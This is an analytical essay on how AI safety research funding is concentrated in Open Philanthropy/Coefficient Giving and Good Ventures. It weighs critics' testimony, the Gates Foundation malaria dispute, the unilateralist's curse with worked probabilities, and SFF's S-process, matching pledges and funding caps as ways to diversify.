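These four effects occur in every field that relies on grants, but where there are many donors, a researcher rejected by one can apply to another. The evidence for the four is uneven. Grant records measure selection fairly well, and the donor has admitted to some blind spots. The only evidence for reputation and anticipation is testimony, much of it from people who lost funding or from the man who withdrew it.

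### Where the 2024 grants went

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted the technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had listed for part of 2024 by type of research. The grants totaled $28 million, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do. The remaining $9 million went to all other research, including work on how models reach their answers and on making them robust against misuse.

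The analysis also found that funding for everything except evaluations fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. Most of the evaluation grants came from Open Philanthropy's call for benchmark proposals.

These measurements are rough because the analysis took a few hours, relied mostly on grant names, and by its own account contains errors. Later figures for the whole year look less lopsided. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put Open Philanthropy's technical safety commitments at roughly $50 million, of which roughly $25 million, or about half, was for benchmarks. But the two sources may define technical safety differently. The public database also omits most grants that other donors made on Open Philanthropy's advice.

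A share of between half and two-thirds still shows a strong preference for one kind of research, though not that the preference was a mistake. The analysis ends with the worry that evaluations will reveal when dangerous systems arrive but won't stop anyone from building them. Berger in effect answers that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics.

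The figures also don't show that the donor turned the field towards evaluations. Governments had just opened institutes to test AI models, so demand for tests was rising anyway, and researchers might have proposed the same projects to any funder. Testing the donor's influence would require comparing researchers who depended on Open Philanthropy with similar ones who had secure university salaries. If the first group moved into benchmarks much faster after the invitation, the funding was probably the reason.

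### When one team is slow

Berger gave two reasons why Open Philanthropy was slow to expand its technical safety grants. One was staffing. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed these grants, decided during 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities. A search for a senior outsider to replace her failed, and Peter Favaloro took over late in the year. The other reason was that earlier grants had disappointing results, and the organisation was too slow to revise its low opinion of such work.

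Berger admitted a similar lapse in information security, which includes work to prevent the theft of advanced AI models. Open Philanthropy had recognised early that this mattered, but in recent years no one on its staff had clearly been in charge of it.

One unfilled job probably delayed a good deal of research, though it would have been a minor problem in a field with several large funders. Some of the $157 million that went to technical safety in 2025 could presumably have gone out a year earlier, but there is no record of how many good projects were waiting.

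An organisation has little reason to invent its own failures, so these admissions are good evidence that the failures happened. But they are a poor guide to how many others occurred, because an organisation can only admit mistakes it has noticed. One critic of Open Philanthropy thinks it steered too many people towards testing models and voluntary safety policies because it trusted AI companies too much. Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser has written that the companies' precautions are inadequate and that the companies need substantial regulation, which suggests that he, at least, doesn't trust them much now.

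### Good Ventures narrows its giving

Open Philanthropy recommended grants, but Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, supplied the money and made the final decisions. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and that, by default, it would not expand into new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures said that working on so many strategies had "stretched us too thin". It also said that the decision was its own and not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

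A cut that is small for the donor can remove most of a small field's income. One grantee estimated that Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year. If so, 5% of that would be $30 million, about what SFF gave to AI safety in all of 2023.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving. People discussing the decision publicly identified several, including research on whether AI systems could have moral status, the welfare of wild animals and insects, and parts of the rationalist community, an intellectual movement that produced much of the early work on AI safety. Some grantees found another donor. For example, the Navigation Fund agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect research through 2026.

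Moskovitz said in that discussion that every area he funded caused stress and took energy, attention and political influence, and that he had much less of these to spare than money. He felt responsible for what grantees did, but he couldn't know them all, and he had disagreed with the results too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. He therefore gave up areas in which he had little conviction and saw a lot of potential for trouble.

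He had thought about insects for a long time, for example, without becoming convinced that helping them was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He did believe in his political work, but it left him anxious about retribution. He said he hoped other donors would take on the causes he was leaving and share both the cost and the work of defending them.

### Did grants have to look obviously safe?

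Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist website LessWrong, lost its Open Philanthropy funding. Its head, Oliver Habryka, told Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton in their podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a good project's reputational risk had to be *obviously* low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

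A grantmaker who gets very little of a donor's time will not want to use it explaining a strange project that is probably harmless. Unusual work then misses out on funding along with embarrassing work, even if the donor would have approved it after a long conversation.

When Good Ventures announced the cuts, Berger said that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that could draw on Good Ventures' limited time, and that its staff would be more constrained in what they could fund. His statement supports Habryka's description of the filter, but not necessarily Habryka's explanation of the motive.

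Habryka is not a neutral source, since he lost funding and thinks Open Philanthropy has done more harm than good. The hosts called the episode one-sided. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it declined and sent a written response.

Moskovitz repeatedly rejected "PR risk" as far too narrow a description of his concern. Giving anonymously could have avoided much of the bad publicity, but it does nothing for a donor who feels responsible for work he has doubts about. In a comment on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, another posting of the same episode, a reader who admitted to knowing little of the background argued that the split was mainly over moral values, and that talk of reputation was partly a way to avoid a long and unpleasant debate.

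Habryka also thought the announcement was misleading. A donor that leaves a cause can still fund an organisation's work on other causes, but he said some groups became ineligible for any money because of their associations, however good their AI safety work was. Moskovitz did not really deny this. He said he had first tried to make finer distinctions, which had not worked, and that "broad strokes" were needed to solve the problem.

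The two men agree on more than their heated argument suggests. Some organisations lost the field's main source of money for reasons other than the expected results of their AI safety work. Moskovitz was entitled to stop funding them, and most people would want some say over what their money supports. If the field had ten donors of his size, few other people would have needed to care about his choices.

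### What Open Philanthropy would and wouldn't fund

Muehlhauser responded to the wider criticism in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (November 2024). He wrote that Open Philanthropy, like most funders, turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, and that people usually guessed the reasons wrongly. Often, he said, the work was good but suited a different donor better. He added that his side of the organisation had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the past year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had just stopped funding.

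He also disputed Habryka's claim that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre. But when pressed, he confirmed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He did not think this had done much damage, because other donors had millions of dollars ready for such work, perhaps tens of millions, and his team had searched for years without finding many good enough proposals.

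Habryka replied that the team didn't know most of the people who could do the work. Neither man offered data, and a shortage of proposals is hard to interpret. The grantmaker would see few applications if few conservatives had good ideas about AI risk, but also if plenty did and worked on something else because they assumed the main funder wasn't interested.

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported a partial reversal. Good Ventures was now willing to support research on the moral status of AI systems. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas. The original decision had stood for over fifteen months, longer than many small organisations can survive without their main grant.

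The next day, in the article that mentioned the possible poor fit between Good Ventures and some conservative groups, Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically offer other donors AI safety opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. This estimate is the nearest thing to a measure of what the field loses by depending on one donor, since it implies that some of the best work was going unfunded while weaker work received money.

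The estimate should be discounted heavily because Coefficient was trying to attract donors and did not publish the calculation. Part of the advantage also comes from who the new donors would be. A conservative group gains credibility from conservative backers, and a group working on European policy gains it from European ones, so a dollar from such backers can achieve more than a dollar from Moskovitz.

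Other donors can't easily replace money that Good Ventures refuses to give. By Berger's count, they provided only about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024 across all its causes. They also had their own interests, and Muehlhauser wrote that they declined most of the grants his organisation recommended to them.

### Guessing what the funder wants

Researchers may censor themselves for fear of losing funding even if the funder never punishes anybody. Suppose a researcher thinks a critical article has a 5% chance of losing her a donor's funding. If that donor provides 20% of her budget, her expected loss is 1% of her budget. If it provides 80%, her expected loss is 4%, and losing the donor would force her to close. Her 5% estimate may be quite wrong, but she can hardly test it without taking the risk.

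The best evidence that dependence on one donor affects what a field works on and says is an exchange between Moskovitz and Habryka. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a "chilling effect", which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce. A donor gains nothing by admitting this, but the evidence is second-hand because Moskovitz was relying on Habryka's account of how other people felt.

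Another critic said that people close to Open Philanthropy habitually checked with one another before saying or doing anything, and that their culture was readier to criticise action than inaction. The critic also said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged some inexperienced advocates from explaining AI risk to policymakers, but conceded that some of this gatekeeping may have prevented harm. That concession is fair, because sensible advice against sending an unprepared advocate to Congress can look to outsiders much like suppression of an inconvenient message.

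Muehlhauser, by contrast, wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all. Grantees often argued for opposite policies, and several regularly criticised the leading AI companies, though he thought such criticism was too rare.

His examples are good evidence against a strict party line. They are weaker evidence about how cautious people are, because those who kept quiet or never applied would not appear among them. They also concern disagreement with Open Philanthropy's staff, and a grantee might feel free to contradict a programme officer but not the couple who provide the money.

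Dependence may also have discouraged people from creating other sources of funding. Habryka had worked on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a scheme to help new donors give. He said that Open Philanthropy refused to support these projects, and that its staff and people close to them discouraged him from pursuing the work. Other participants in the discussion said that refusing to fund SFF was not unreasonable, because it already had a rich backer in Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz apologised in case Open Philanthropy had dissuaded Habryka, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time and energy.

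The reversal of October 2025 could be used to test whether people had been holding back proposals they expected to be refused. They probably had, in large numbers, if proposals for right-of-centre policy work and research on AI moral status rose sharply once Good Ventures was willing to fund them again, while proposals on neighbouring topics stayed flat. Coefficient has the application records needed to check.

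### AI fellows in Washington

A dominant donor also exposes the field to political attack. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology experts in government. Some of its fellows worked for senators leading the debate on AI legislation.

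Critics feared the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also thought strict rules, such as licences for building advanced models, could protect the leading AI companies from smaller rivals. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the fellows answered to the offices that hosted them, not to the donor.

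The reporting established who paid and where the fellows worked, but it is an inference that the fellows changed the content of any bill. The inference is reasonable to explore, because donors pay for such programmes expecting expertise to make a difference. However, an adviser can make a difference without serving the donor's agenda.

Congress also had few good alternatives, because it employs few technical experts of its own. In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were helping to pay through a scientific association for another group of AI fellows in Senate offices. A senator who refused philanthropic help might have relied on experts the industry helped pay for, or had no experts at all.

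The attention spread to other grantees that same month, when Politico reported that RAND, a large research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND denied that its funders determined its advice. By 2025 the opponents of AI regulation were much better organised. Investors and executives from the industry launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, which its leaders presented as a counterweight to a large campaign to slow AI down.

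Berger wrote that he had not predicted how strongly opponents would mobilise, and wondered whether safety advocates had made avoidable mistakes. Muehlhauser answered the charge of partisanship by saying that almost all the American policy work his organisation funded was bipartisan or nonpartisan. He conceded that most people in AI policy were personally left of centre and had more contacts on that side.

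It is hard to say how much of the opposition was due to the donor. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would have fought regulation whoever funded its supporters. But relying on one donor made those supporters easier to attack, because a reporter could connect a Senate fellow, a think tank and a research group through a single list of grants, and each then had to answer for the others.

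Moskovitz responded to criticism by explaining less. He wrote that people used any new information as "additional attack surface area", so he would rather be "less legible". His reaction is understandable, since he had just spent hours arguing with strangers about his own money. But when a dominant donor explains fewer of its decisions, its grantees have to guess more.

### The malaria "cartel"

Malaria researchers had a similar argument over the Gates Foundation. In 2007 Arata Kochi, the head of the WHO's malaria programme, complained about the foundation in a memo to the organisation's director-general, Margaret Chan. Donald McNeil reported on the memo in *The New York Times* in February 2008 (*Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*).

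Kochi accepted that the foundation's money was crucial but thought its dominance could stifle the diversity of scientists' views. He wrote that many of the world's leading malaria scientists belonged to a "cartel" because their research funding was linked. Each had an interest in protecting the others' work, so independent reviewers for research proposals were becoming hard to find. He also objected to what he saw as pressure on the WHO to recommend treatments that the foundation's researchers favoured.

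Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, disagreed. He said that the foundation did not hold scientists captive and that it encouraged a lot of external review.

Kochi was a well-placed insider, but he had an obvious interest in the outcome. The WHO was used to setting malaria policy, and a rich foundation with its own experts threatened that role. He did not count how many reviewers had conflicts of interest, or show that scientists had changed their published views. Yamada had just as much at stake, and encouraging review does not ensure that there are enough independent people to do it.

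One of the disputes behind the memo was over a method in which health workers give babies a malaria drug during routine vaccination visits, whether or not the babies are infected. The foundation had paid for trials of the method, but Kochi's programme doubted that the evidence justified recommending it. An analysis of six trials, published in 2009, found that the method reduced malaria cases in infants by about 30%. The WHO recommended it the following year for areas with a lot of malaria and little resistance to the drug, but very few countries adopted it.

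The foundation's scientists therefore seem to have been broadly right that the treatment worked, and Kochi had some reason to doubt that it should be promoted so strongly. Neither point settles his complaint about the reviewers. Scientists with linked funding can reach the correct answer, but outsiders, including the governments that must decide whether to use a treatment, then have less reason to trust it.

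Malaria research was better protected against dependence on one donor than AI safety is now. The American and British governments and the Wellcome Trust, a large British foundation, also paid for it, so a scientist who fell out with the Gates Foundation could apply elsewhere. The Gates Foundation could ask the US Institute of Medicine to review the infant treatment, because plenty of doctors and statisticians who had never worked on malaria could judge a drug trial. AI safety has few agreed methods for outsiders to check, and the people best able to judge a proposal often work at an AI company or hold a grant from Coefficient.

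## Would several large funders do better than one?

A second funder as large as Coefficient Giving would give AI safety researchers somewhere else to apply after a rejection. Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, argued in 2026 that it would be better to have two Coefficients of its present size in 2027 than one twice as large.

Lewars acknowledged that he has an interest in the answer. He runs an advisory firm, Ultra Philanthropy, and manages a global health fund that gives about $3 million a year and could use much more. Donors who decide against giving everything to Coefficient are his likely clients, and he told readers to discount his arguments for this reason.

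### Could anyone else take over?

A grantee with many funders can still depend heavily on one, because a dozen small funders can't replace a very large one. Lewars therefore proposes testing for dependence by asking whether anyone else could become the grantee's main funder if the current one withdrew.

Whether several large funders would do better than one depends on the size of the grantee. The largest award listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) was about $2.0 million, for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A grant of that size would cover more than half the budget of any group spending less than about $4 million a year. But SFF could not come close to matching the more than $70 million that Coefficient's grantmakers have recommended for Redwood Research over two years.

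The test measures whether another funder could step in, but not whether it would. A second large funder with the same opinions as the first might drop the same grantees at the same time. If one of two equal funders left, the other would also have its own commitments, and could support the groups that lost funding only by dropping some of its existing grantees. The field would still lose half its money, rather than all of it.

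Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of their plans. This is one insider's anecdote, but it fits the other testimony that grantees try to guess what the donor wants. He also doubts that one organisation can be good at making grants of every size. A $100,000 grant to a new group needs a quick decision and a tolerance for failure, while a $100 million grant needs months of checking. He would like some funders to specialise in new groups and others in groups that are ready to grow.

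His claim about capacity is weaker. He doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, so he expects a large influx of new money to sit unspent if it all goes to the current leading grantmakers. Coefficient is on course to roughly double its giving in 2026 and has nearly tripled its AI commitments. Some of that growth came from multi-year grants, though, and Coefficient can't keep lengthening its grants indefinitely.

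In 2006 Warren Buffett promised most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of starting his own, and many people praised him for putting results before ego. Lewars thinks a separate Buffett foundation would have served the world better, since Gates could have paid for the Gates Foundation's existing work himself. Buffett later cut the Gates Foundation out of his estate plans, but Lewars doesn't claim that worries about concentrating money in one foundation were the main reason.

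### What a second giant would cost

The best argument for a single large funder is that it already has the people. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and more than half of those working on AI safety are at Coefficient. A new foundation would probably recruit from Coefficient, which would slow down the best-staffed funder in the field while the new one gained experience. The new foundation's early decisions would probably be worse than Coefficient's. If it hired people with the same training, friends and assumptions, the disruption would add very little diversity to the field.

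Two funders also have to read many of the same applications. Luke Muehlhauser estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient moves more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, ten new grantmakers who spent a year repeating checks already done elsewhere would delay more than $300 million in grants. His estimate is disputed, but even a third of that $300 million is more than most funders in the field give in a year.

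Two funders that don't talk to each other can also both pay for the same work, or each can hold back in the hope that the other will pay, which can leave the grantee unfunded. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* presented a process that several funders could share as a way to avoid both problems.

Most of these drawbacks should shrink with time. New grantmakers gain experience, and Lewars points out that about 260,000 aid workers recently lost their jobs, so Coefficient's staff aren't the only people worth hiring. Some repeated checking is also useful, because a second reader may catch what the first missed. The most serious objection concerns projects that do harm, and it doesn't go away as funders mature.

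### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported one or two dozen rabbits from England to hunt. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to show that when any one of several people can launch a project alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful projects go ahead too often. Honest mistakes are enough to cause this, even if nobody is selfish or careless.

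In their model, each of N people estimates the value of a project whose true value is V\*, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each estimate equals V\* plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one person wrongly thinks a harmful project is good is:

p = 1 − F(−V\*)

The chance that at least one of the N people makes this mistake is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

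The second formula assumes that each person's error is independent of the others'. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the project's true value is −1. A single person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does is about 50%.

Professional funders are probably more careful than that. The table assumes that each funder has a 5% chance of backing a given harmful project and a 60% chance of backing a given good one. These rates are invented, and every row assumes that the funders decide independently.

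| Who must approve | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 5% | 60% |
| Either of two funders | 10% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 99% |
| Any one of fifteen | 54% | over 99.9% |
| Any two of five | 2% | 91% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 68% |

A second funder raises the good project's chance of being funded by 24 percentage points and the harmful project's by about 5. If the two kinds of project are equally common, the second funder is worth having unless the harm from a typical harmful project is more than five times the benefit from a typical good one. Going from five funders to fifteen raises the harmful project's chance by 31 points and the good project's by only one.

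Lewars responds to concerns about the curse by arguing that there is only enough money for perhaps a dozen large funders, and certainly not for a hundred. The table suggests that a dozen acting independently could already be too many when projects are dangerous. It supports his case for a second or third very large funder much better than the case for a separate foundation for every new AI billionaire.

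The curse is also milder when people can undo their mistakes, as Bostrom and colleagues note. A useless training course wastes money until its funder stops paying for it, but a paper that explains how to make a pathogen more contagious can't be unpublished. Most AI safety grants are probably more like the training course.

### When funders think alike

Real funders read the same papers, ask the same experts and hire each other's staff, so their judgments aren't independent. Suppose five funders reach the same verdict half the time, because they all rely on the same advice, and judge independently the other half. The harmful project's chance of finding a backer falls from 23% to 14%. But with two funders who share verdicts just as often, the good project's chance also falls, from 84% to 72%. Shared views therefore give some protection against the curse, but they also remove some of the benefit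 of having several funders.

Having several funders is riskier when they share a mistake. If everyone in the field has learned to underestimate a certain danger, each funder might back a harmful project 20% of the time instead of 5%. With five such funders, at least one would back it 67% of the time if their errors were otherwise independent. A new foundation staffed from the old one would do little to correct the shared mistake and would add another chance to act on it.

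Unlike merely holding the same opinions, exchanging information can make everyone more accurate. In the bell-curve example, one person alone lets the harmful project through 16% of the time, and five people who act separately let it through 58% of the time. If the five averaged their estimates and followed the average, the figure would be about 1%.

That result supports Lewars, who wants funders to compare notes, but it also supports his opponents, because a single foundation could ask five of its staff to write down their estimates separately and then average them. The formula applies whoever employs them. Lewars answers that people in different organisations hedge more effectively against each other's mistakes. He offers no data, but colleagues who share a manager and eat lunch together do have more reason to converge.

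### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

The obvious approach is for funders to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. This can fail because they don't know about one another, because the information is dangerous to spread, or because they still disagree afterwards.

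Funders can also set a higher threshold for funding a project, without talking to each other. Sensible bidders at an auction bid below their own estimate of the prize's value because the winner is often the person who has overestimated it. A funder can likewise ask what a project is worth on the assumption that every other funder has looked at it and said no. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone funder should act on any estimate above zero. With two funders, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, each should require one above 1. This only works as intended if the funders know roughly how many others there are and expect them to be equally cautious.

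The last option is to **defer**, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". People keep their own opinions but follow a law, an existing custom or a majority vote. When no vote is possible, they act only if they think a majority would agree. American biologists did something similar when they paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in 1975.

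Lewars is almost right to say that none of the paper's remedies is to empower a single decision-maker. The exception is letting the tallest person decide, which Bostrom and colleagues show would lift the curse because it leaves one person's errors instead of the worst of everybody's. They offer it mainly to make a theoretical point, and object that it gives no protection against the tallest person's own biases. The same objection applies to leaving every decision to the richest donor.

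Conformity also makes it harder for grantees to get funding. If five funders agreed to back only what most of them liked, a researcher would in effect be applying to one committee, and the good project's chance of getting money would fall from 99% to 68%. If every funder had a veto, that chance would be only 8%. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also worried that conformity could help groups that are already powerful to coordinate and become more so. Large funders who coordinate every grant would restore the monopsony that Lewars wants to break up.

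The best rule is probably to coordinate only where mistakes are irreversible. Funders could decide alone on ordinary grants and require a second funder's approval for anything that might spread dangerous knowledge or provoke a political backlash. Under the table's assumptions, requiring any two of five funders to agree does better than a single funder on both measures. But someone has to decide which grants need a second approval, and an overconfident funder may get that wrong too.

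How much weight the curse deserves is disputed. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that it is "not at all clear" their principle would have improved history. But they add that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful corrective. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a later reply, emphasizes their concession about history.

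Because of the unilateralist's curse, a funder of last resort should ask the others why they declined before paying for a project. Their absence is no evidence that the project is harmful if they were free-riding or lacked legal authority, as officials said they did at Vinca, but it is strong evidence if several of them studied the project and thought it dangerous.

### Several judges, one donor

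Some of the benefits of several funders come from having several people judge grants, and a single donor can get these without anyone starting a new funder. One way is regranting, in which the donor gives other people budgets to make grants from. The FTX Future Fund used it heavily. Regrantors can make grants within days and often know people whom a foundation's staff would never meet.

Regranting also recreates the unilateralist's curse within one donor's budget, because each regrantor can act alone. Small budgets limit how much money a regrantor can waste, but a cheap project can still do serious harm. The donor is also still associated with grants they didn't choose, which wouldn't suit someone who feels as responsible for grantees as Dustin Moskovitz does.

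SFF uses a more elaborate method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The funder chooses a panel of evaluators, called recommenders. In 2025 Tallinn had twelve, six in a main track and three each in tracks concerned with fairness and freedom.
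2. Recommenders draw a curve for each application they assess. The curve represents how valuable the first dollar would be, how quickly the value falls, and when more money would be useless.
3. They meet to discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, to represent how much he values letting each of them direct his money.
5. A program allocates the budget in small steps, such as $1,000 at a time. Each step goes to the recommender the funder values most at that point, who passes it to the application that he or she values most. The program then updates the values and repeats.
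6. The funder makes any final adjustments and decides whether to pay.

Suppose a recommender has $200,000 to direct between two groups. She thinks the first dollar to one group is worth 10 points, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $200,000. For the other group, the value starts at 6 points and reaches zero at $300,000. The program gives the first $80,000 to the first group, until another dollar there is also worth 6 points. It then splits the rest so that the next dollar is equally valuable in both, which gives the first group about $114,000 in total and the second about $86,000.

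An applicant needs only one keen supporter on the panel, because recommenders can't vote against a grant, though they can try to talk its supporter out of it. In 2025 the freedom track supplied $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the fairness track supplied nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund partly offsets the influence of single supporters with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated panel member whose curves are the average of everyone else's. The simulated member allocated nothing to the institute but supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI, which suggests that FAR.AI had broad but milder support. It directed only about a tenth of the round's $34.3 million, so enthusiasts still decided where most of the money went.

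Some evidence suggests that the method finds grants a single judge would miss. A recommender from an earlier round, which gave out $9.6 million, wrote that any panel member deciding alone would have returned a substantial part of that sum. Together, the panel found uses for almost all of it. This is the expected result of having several judges, but it doesn't show whether the extra grants were good.

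The same recommender thought shared views had narrowed the choices. Most of the money went to applicants with an explicit link to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, even though SFF has no formal tie to it. He was a critic of the movement, so he was more inclined than most to see its influence. But a panel drawn from a small community will tend to like that community's projects, whatever software it uses.

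The Survival and Flourishing Fund also makes speculation grants, early payments that individual grantors can approve before a funding round ends. Applications to the fund automatically request one. Grantors get larger budgets if later panels rate their choices highly, which rewards good judgement but may also reward gambling. One critic imagined a grant with a 10% chance of looking better than all the others combined, but a large enough chance of harm to make it bad on average. A grantor who cared only about future budgets might approve it.

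The S-process lets several people judge a field's grants, but it doesn't increase the number of donors. If Tallinn had stopped giving in 2025, the twelve recommenders would have had no money to recommend grants from.

### Matches and caps

A donor can also use its money to attract other donors. In 2025 SFF began offering matching pledges, which it pays only as outside donations arrive. For SFF to pay a $300,000 pledge in full, outside donors must give $100,000 if the matching rate is three to one, or $600,000 if it is half to one. Applicants who agreed to take some of their funding as matching pledges got a boost in the allocation. These pledges made up about $9.7 million, or 28%, of the 2025 recommendations.

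The match rate determines how much a match can diversify a grantee's funding. If the funder gives three dollars for every outside dollar, outsiders supply only a quarter of the combined money, but if it gives fifty cents, they supply two-thirds. A low rate is also riskier for the grantee, which may fail to raise enough to collect the full pledge. The match achieves little if the outside donors would have given anyway, or if the supposedly outside money comes from Coefficient.

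A cap limits one funder's share of a grantee's budget. Many of the strongest groups that Coefficient Giving supports want less than half of their money to come from any one source. Under a 50% cap, each dollar from another funder lets the group accept one more dollar from its main funder. Under a cap of c, that amount is c/(1 − c) dollars, which is $4 for an 80% cap and about 33 cents for a 25% cap.

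Capping one funder's share of a group's budget harms the group when no other money is available. A group with a $1 million budget, $800,000 of it from Coefficient, would have to shrink to $400,000 under a 50% cap unless it found new donors. It would be more independent, but it would lose most of its staff.

### Are outside donors' grants two to five times better?

Lewars supports his case with Coefficient Giving's estimate that it can offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. A marginal grant is the last one a funder considers worth making, so it should be less cost-effective than the average grant. Outside donors could easily do better by funding Good Ventures' best grants, but this would achieve little because Good Ventures would have funded those anyway. The estimate matters only if it refers to work that Good Ventures won't fund or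 can't fund alone.

Caps could explain part of it. Suppose a group's work is worth v per dollar, where Good Ventures' marginal grant is worth 1. Under a 50% cap, an outside dollar brings in a dollar from Good Ventures too, and together they produce 2v. But that second dollar would otherwise have gone to a marginal grant worth 1, so the outside donor's real contribution is:

2v − 1

If v is 1, the match adds nothing. If v is 1.5, the outside dollar is worth twice a marginal one, and if v is 3, five times. For the estimate to be right, the projects waiting behind Good Ventures' caps would need to be only moderately better than its marginal ones. Coefficient hasn't published its calculation, so this only shows that a multiple of two to five is possible.

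The multiple has probably fallen since 2025, even if the estimate was right then. The first outside donors could fund the best of the neglected projects, leaving weaker ones for later donors. According to Manifund's figures, other funders gave about $157 million in 2025 and expected to give about $850 million in 2026. Good Ventures is also now willing to consider some of the work it used to refuse.

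Coefficient could test the claim by mixing the grants it recommends to outside donors with Good Ventures' marginal grants, removing the names, and asking independent evaluators to score them. The evaluators would need to know how much of each group's other income depended on the grant, but not who had funded it.

The estimate supports Lewars less than it first appears to, because it concerns grants that Coefficient itself recommends. A donor who follows that advice gives the grantee another source of money without independently judging the project. The same is true of donors who use the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of projects that Tallinn's recommenders would have funded further. Coefficient seems to recognise this, since it said it was also glad to have advisers working independently of it, such as Longview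 and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

### Is diversification arithmetically impossible?

Some people think all this advice is futile while one donor supplies most of the money. By one calculation, Open Philanthropy gave 89% of the money from effective altruist donors in 2023, or $691 million of about $778 million. If grantees have no other income, its average share of their budgets, weighted by budget size, must also be 89%. The person who made the calculation concluded that most organisations could not diversify, and that many should accept their dependence rather than halve their work to escape it.

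The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion about most organisations doesn't follow, because an average weighted by size mostly describes the largest ones. For example, a field might have a budget of $100 million, with $89 million from one donor. One giant organisation spends $80 million, all from that donor. Twenty small ones spend $1 million each, with $450,000 from the donor and $550,000 from others. The donor pays for 89% of the field, but 20 of the 21 organisations get most of their money elsewhere.

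The 89% figure excludes $318 million from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs money from many donors, because much of that money comes from people outside the movement. Including it would reduce Open Philanthropy's share to about 63%, though some money might then be counted twice. Groups can also earn fees or win grants from governments and ordinary foundations. After Lightcone lost its Open Philanthropy funding, it raised more than $1.1 million in a month.

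AI safety groups could now diversify their funding with much less loss to the field. If every group had refused to take more than half its money from Coefficient in 2025, Coefficient could have placed at most $157 million, the amount that all the other funders gave. The field would have lost at least 45% of its tracked money. The same rule would cost the field as little as 8% on the figures expected for 2026. The real loss would be higher, because other funders' money doesn't always go to the groups that need it to match Coefficient's grants, and some critics of AI companies won't take money from the OpenAI Foundation.

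Small donors can't ease those limits much further. Another funder of SFF's size would have reduced Open Philanthropy's 2023 share from 89% to 85%. According to an estimate from the same source, only about 100 people or families in the world could give on the scale of Moskovitz and Tuna.

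## Can money made in AI pay for independent scrutiny of AI?

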